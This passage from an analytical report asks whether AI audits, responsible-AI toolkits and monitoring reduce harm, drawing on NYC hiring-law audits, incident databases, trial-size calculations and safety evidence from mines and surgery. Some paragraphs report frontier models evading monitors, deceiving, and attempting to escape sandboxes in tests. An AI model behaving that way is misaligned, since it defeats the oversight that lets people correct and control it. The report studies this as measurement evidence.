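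These figures do not mean that more than 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such software at all. Others may have decided the law did not apply to them, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human decision. An employer whose managers glance at each score before rejecting someone could argue that its software falls outside the rules. Outsiders cannot tell any of these employers from one that ignores the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

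Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold. This might mean that most hiring software treats groups similarly, but it might equally mean that employers with bad results stopped using the software or found a reason why they did not have to publish them.

The city's own checks did little to resolve this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, whereas the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations. Those violations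 are unconfirmed, but the large gap suggests that the department was missing problems a careful reader could find.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the review's recommendations. The department has particular trouble spotting employers that neither disclose their software nor post an audit, because job applicants are unlikely to complain about software they haven't been told about.

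None of this evidence shows whether the audits made hiring software fairer. Employers that comply with the law will publish a new ratio every year, so researchers could look for an answer by following one product's ratios over several years. They would have to check that any change in the ratios did not come only from the employer changing which data it included.

### What differed between the cases

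Four conditions might explain why the face-analysis companies responded so clearly:

| | Gender Shades | Frontier model findings | Local Law 144 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public naming | Yes, three rivals together | Yes, the model or developer is identifiable | Employers publish their own results, if they decide that the law applies |
| Simple, repeatable measure | Error rates on one set of photographs | Varies from report to report | Impact ratio, but each audit may use different data |
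| Re-test | Yes, by outsiders after 15 months | The study examined public documents, not repaired models | A new audit every year |
| Legal duty to respond | None | Rarely any | A duty to audit and publish, but not to fix |

Publicly naming developers can't be enough by itself, because readers could also identify the developers behind the 154 frontier findings with no public response. Naming probably works better when the finding is a simple measure. An error rate of about one in three for darker-skinned women fits in a headline, and customers can compare it across companies. A finding that a model sometimes evades its monitors under certain test conditions is harder to compare, and the developer can more easily dispute what it means.

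How hard a problem is to fix, and whether the fix improves the product, may matter more than any of these four differences. The face-analysis companies could apparently make much of the improvement by using more varied training data, and their products became more accurate overall, which is good for sales. A frontier developer may not know how to remove a tendency to deceive, and a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology will also frustrate some biologists. Three cases with so many differences between them are too few to show how much each condition contributed.

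We can learn least from these cases about the effect of a legal duty to fix faults, since neither the face-analysis companies nor New York's employers had one under the audit scheme. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a lighter arrangement: the auditor gives its full findings to a public oversight body as well as to the company. That body could then ask about each repair, even if some details had to remain secret. Illinois's yearly audits of frontier developers could provide the missing re-test if each auditor starts by checking the previous year's findings.

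## Do toolkits and audits reduce incidents?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to show that a toolkit or an audit reduced AI incidents. The closest result is from Gender Shades, an audit after which companies greatly reduced their products' errors on test photographs, but nobody counted how many people the products had harmed before and after it.

To show that a toolkit reduced incidents, researchers would have to count the harms, adjust for how much people used the systems, and compare the result with what would have happened without the toolkit. The studies that come closest lack at least that comparison.

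### What companies report about themselves

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) anonymously surveyed 975 senior executives who had some responsibility for AI at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Almost all of the organisations (99%) had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% had lost more than $1 million.

Companies with more controls seemed to do better. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that companies with defined responsible AI principles had experienced 30% fewer risks than those without. Companies that had lost more than $10 million had an average of 4.5 of the ten recommended controls in place, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less.

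This is what we would expect if controls prevent losses, but the same pattern could appear if they did nothing. Suppose there are 100 well-run companies, which lose $1 million each, and 100 badly run ones, which lose $4 million each. Writing down principles has no effect on the losses, but well-run companies are more likely to do it:

| | With principles | Without principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
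| Well-run companies | 80 | 20 |
| Badly run companies | 20 | 80 |
| Average loss | $1.6 million | $3.4 million |

The companies with principles lose 53% less, entirely because of who adopted them.

The executives' answers may also be unreliable. When EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right, and only 6% of chief executives did. People who can't tell which control fits a risk may not know which controls their company has. An executive who has just reported a $10 million loss may be more willing to admit that the controls were poor.

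The survey also counts only the company's own losses. The two most common risks were breaking AI regulations (57%) and setbacks to sustainability goals (55%). If hiring software wrongly rejected 500 people and none of them found out, the company using it might have no loss to report.

Such comparisons can easily mislead. In a 2025 survey of 1,221 people by BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review*, 85% said their organisations were implementing responsible AI, up from 52% in 2022. BCG also notes that the AI Incident Database recorded 51% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024. It is more likely that companies' much greater use of AI led to both increases than that responsible AI programmes caused incidents. EY's correlation needs the same caution, even though the finding is more welcome.

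### Incidents with no visible monitoring

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) studied incidents instead of companies. It took the AI Incident Database's records for 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and other cases that had little to do with how a company oversees its system, which left 480 incidents. It then ran automated keyword searches for signs that someone had monitored the system, reported the incident or withdrawn the product.

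For 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of post-market monitoring, in which the provider keeps checking a system after putting it on the market. The EU's AI Act will require such monitoring for high-risk systems, but the requirement did not yet apply when these incidents happened.

The larger problem is that public records rarely describe a company's internal controls. Outsiders supply most of the information, and Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents in the comparison with company filings. If half of the companies monitored their systems and news reports mentioned it one time in five, a keyword search would find monitoring in only 10% of incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues found continuous monitoring in 9.4%, which is compatible with monitoring being fairly common.

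Companies' own monitoring detected 24 of the incidents, while journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders revealed the other 456. The researchers coded 87.5% of the first group as complying at least partly with the EU monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the second. Much of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers counted how an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring. An incident that the company found itself was therefore likely to be coded as compliant.

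Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 is a small number, that companies which monitor may be better managed in general, and that the database probably misses problems which companies fix quietly. They do not present the comparison as a causal estimate.

Even if every case were coded perfectly, the study couldn't show whether monitoring prevents incidents, because it includes only incidents. Finding that 77% of burgled houses had no alarm, for example, would suggest that alarms prevent burglaries only if a smaller share of other houses had no alarm.

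### Why incident counts mislead

The most obvious test of whether AI is becoming safer is whether incidents are falling, and they aren't. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. In September 2026, the latest entry on the AI Incident Database's front page was incident 1697, which is the highest number assigned and not necessarily the total.

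The database has also been adding entries faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025. Atherton's February 2026 roundup has 108 for November to January, and the August 2026 roundup has 148 for May to July.

But entries are dated by when an editor added them, not when the harm occurred. The August roundup includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. At least 15 of its 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

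It is also unclear what counts as one incident. If a pharmacy chatbot gives the same wrong dose to 500 parents, an editor might record one incident or 500. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists this as an unresolved question.

Even a perfect count would need a denominator. Suppose pharmacy chatbots cause 100 overdoses in one year and 200 in the next, while the number of conversations triples:

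| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overdoses | 100 | 200 |
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million |
| Overdoses per million conversations | 10 | 6.7 |

The number of overdoses has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third. The count still matters to hospitals, which have twice as many overdoses to treat. The rate is a better measure of whether developers have made the chatbots safer, though it could also fall because new customers ask easier questions.

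Nobody has a good measure of how much people use AI across the economy. The OECD instead measures incidents as a share of all AI news, and says this share has fallen. That could be because AI became safer, or because journalists wrote more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

Incident counts also rise when people look harder for incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour by frontier models, including attempts to get around safeguards and escape from sandboxes. Most are not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests in which the companies tried to make the models misbehave.

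The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how many tests it runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, a company that ran such a test 200,000 times would have 3,000 attempts to report, while a company that never ran it would have none.

The same uncertainty affects counts from everyday use. The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of AI systems that lie, ignore instructions or escape users' control. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The systems may have behaved worse in July, but more people may also have been using agents or posting about what went wrong.

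Companies have a legal reason not to investigate harms too closely, because their written records can become evidence for people who sue them (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, cites a trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. A company that adopts a toolkit and carefully records its failures could end up with a worse public record than a competitor that records nothing.

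### How large a trial would have to be

Well-run companies are keener to adopt a toolkit, and a trial could deal with this problem by giving one to companies chosen at random. Such a trial would be difficult because publicly reported incidents are rare for any one company.

Take these assumptions:

- Without the toolkit, there are 2 reported incidents per 100 firm-years. (A firm-year is one company using AI for one year.)
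- The toolkit reduces this by 30%, to 1.4.
- The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.
- Incidents happen independently of each other.

The number of firm-years needed in each group is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 + 0.014) / (0.020 − 0.014)² ≈ 7,400

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The second bracket reflects the random variation in the two counts, and the last bracket is the difference the researchers hope to detect. They would expect about 148 incidents in the group without the toolkit and 104 in the group with it.

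A trial could follow 3,700 companies in each group for two years. This isn't feasible for frontier developers, because a trial with 20 in each group, which is probably more than exist, would take 370 years.

The starting rate of 2 per 100 is a guess, and so is the size of the reduction. Changing either makes a big difference:

| Reported incidents per 100 firm-years, without the toolkit | Reduction | Firm-years needed in each group |
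| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 2,400 |
| 2 | 30% | 7,400 |
| 2 | 10% | 74,000 |
| 20 | 30% | 740 |

Real trials would probably need to be larger than this, because incidents are not independent. A few companies, such as Alphabet, have many incidents, so the result could depend on which group those companies were assigned to.

Randomisation doesn't solve the reporting problem either. Suppose there are 10 harmful events per 100 firm-years and the public hears about 20% of them, which gives the 2 reported incidents. The toolkit prevents 3 of the 10, but it also teaches teams to notice and disclose problems, so the public hears about 30% of the remaining 7, or 2.1 incidents. The toolkit would appear to have slightly increased harm when it had prevented 30% of it. Researchers would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on what companies choose to disclose.

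### Near misses and staged rollouts

Researchers could run a smaller trial by counting near misses, such as a parent noticing the chatbot's wrong dose before giving the medicine. If near misses were ten times as common as reported incidents, the trial would need only a tenth as many firm-years, as in the last row of the table. But this works only if a toolkit that reduces near misses also reduces harm. A warning to check the packet could prevent overdoses while increasing near misses, because more parents would catch the mistake.

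Finding near misses also depends on reporting even more than finding incidents does. McGregor describes how airlines collect them by treating a first failure as a chance to learn, not a reason to punish. AI companies don't yet have that culture. Software could search both groups' logs in the same way without relying on staff to come forward, but it would miss some cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

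A company could also test one safeguard at a time on individual conversations. If the pharmacy chatbot gives a wrong dose in one conversation per 1,000, detecting a 30% reduction takes about 148,000 conversations with the safeguard and the same number without it. A busy chatbot could have that many conversations in a few weeks, although a person or software would have to check the answers. This test would show whether a particular safeguard works, but not whether a toolkit leads teams to choose good safeguards. Testing that would require comparing teams, and a company has far fewer teams than conversations.

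For a whole toolkit, a staged rollout is more practical. Suppose a company has 60 product teams and gives the toolkit to ten more of them each quarter, in random order. Every quarter until the last, researchers can compare the teams that have it with those still waiting, and each team with its own past. Because the order is random, teams with keener managers are no more likely to go first, as they might have in the earlier example of the Leeds and Cardiff offices. If the company switches to a better language model halfway through, both groups benefit, so the researchers are less likely to credit the toolkit for the improvement. Managers may also accept this design more easily than an ordinary trial, since every team gets the toolkit in the end.

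The design has weaknesses. Teams talk to each other, so those still waiting for the toolkit may copy its best parts. And if the benefits take two years to appear, the researchers will have no comparison group left by then.

### Evidence from mines, workplaces and surgery

Other industries have tested disclosure, inspections and checklists against injuries and deaths, with mixed results:

| Setting | Comparison | Result |
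| --- | --- | --- |
| US mines whose owners had to put safety records in financial reports | Mines whose owners did not have to | 13% fewer injuries; 11% fewer citations for safety violations |
| 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors chose at random | 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen | 9.4% fewer injuries; 26% lower injury costs |
| Surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world | The same hospitals beforehand | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%; complications from 11.0% to 7.0% |
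| Surgical checklist in 101 hospitals in Ontario | The same hospitals beforehand | Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, neither a significant change |

Allmendinger and colleagues cite the mines as a case where disclosure made people safer. The figures come from a 2017 paper by Hans Christensen and colleagues. The safety records were already public elsewhere, so the improvement came from putting them where investors and senior managers would see them. The same approach could apply to AI, for instance if companies had to summarise audit findings in their annual reports.

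AI lacks the rest of the safety system that mines have. Federal inspectors visit mines regularly, and operators must report both injuries and hours worked, so anyone can calculate an injury rate. An AI company required to publish its safety record would first have to decide what to count.

The Californian study, published by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson in 2012, is the closest of these to an experiment on audits, because the state had chosen workplaces for inspection at random within high-hazard industries. The researchers took their injury figures from workers' compensation claims rather than companies' own logs, which can show more injuries after an inspection simply because record-keeping has improved.

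Random selection would be easy to copy. New York City, for example, could choose at random which employers to check under Local Law 144, then compare their hiring with that of employers it didn't check. But independent records of harm, such as insurance claims after crashes involving self-driving cars, exist for only a few uses of AI, not including hiring software.

The inspectors could also fine an employer and order it to remove a hazard, powers that most AI auditors lack. The Belfer Center study found a specific public response to only 14% of significant findings about frontier models. Even with the inspectors' powers, injuries fell by less than 10%. If AI audits had an effect of that size, a trial would need something like the 74,000 firm-years in the earlier table to detect it.

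Surgical checklists are the closest equivalent to a toolkit. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking that antibiotics have been given on time. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported the large early gains in 2009. Their study had no control group, and the hospitals had agreed to take part and received help introducing the checklist. David Urbach and colleagues reported the Ontario results in 2014, after the province had made hospitals publish how often they used the checklist. Nearly all the hospitals reported very high use, but staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

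Checklists may still help despite the Ontario result. The data were compatible with anything from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of 3%, and complications there were already much rarer than in the eight hospitals, which left less room to improve. In Norway, Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. How staff use a checklist probably matters as much as what is on it, which fits AI practitioners' complaints about box-ticking.

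Surgeons also had two advantages that AI teams mostly lack. First, several items on their checklist were already known to prevent harm. For example, giving antibiotics before an incision reduces infections. There is no comparable evidence that an item such as "consider the effects on vulnerable users" prevents harm. Second, a hospital can find out within 30 days whether a patient has died, while the team behind a benefits assistant may never hear from the people it wrongly turned away.
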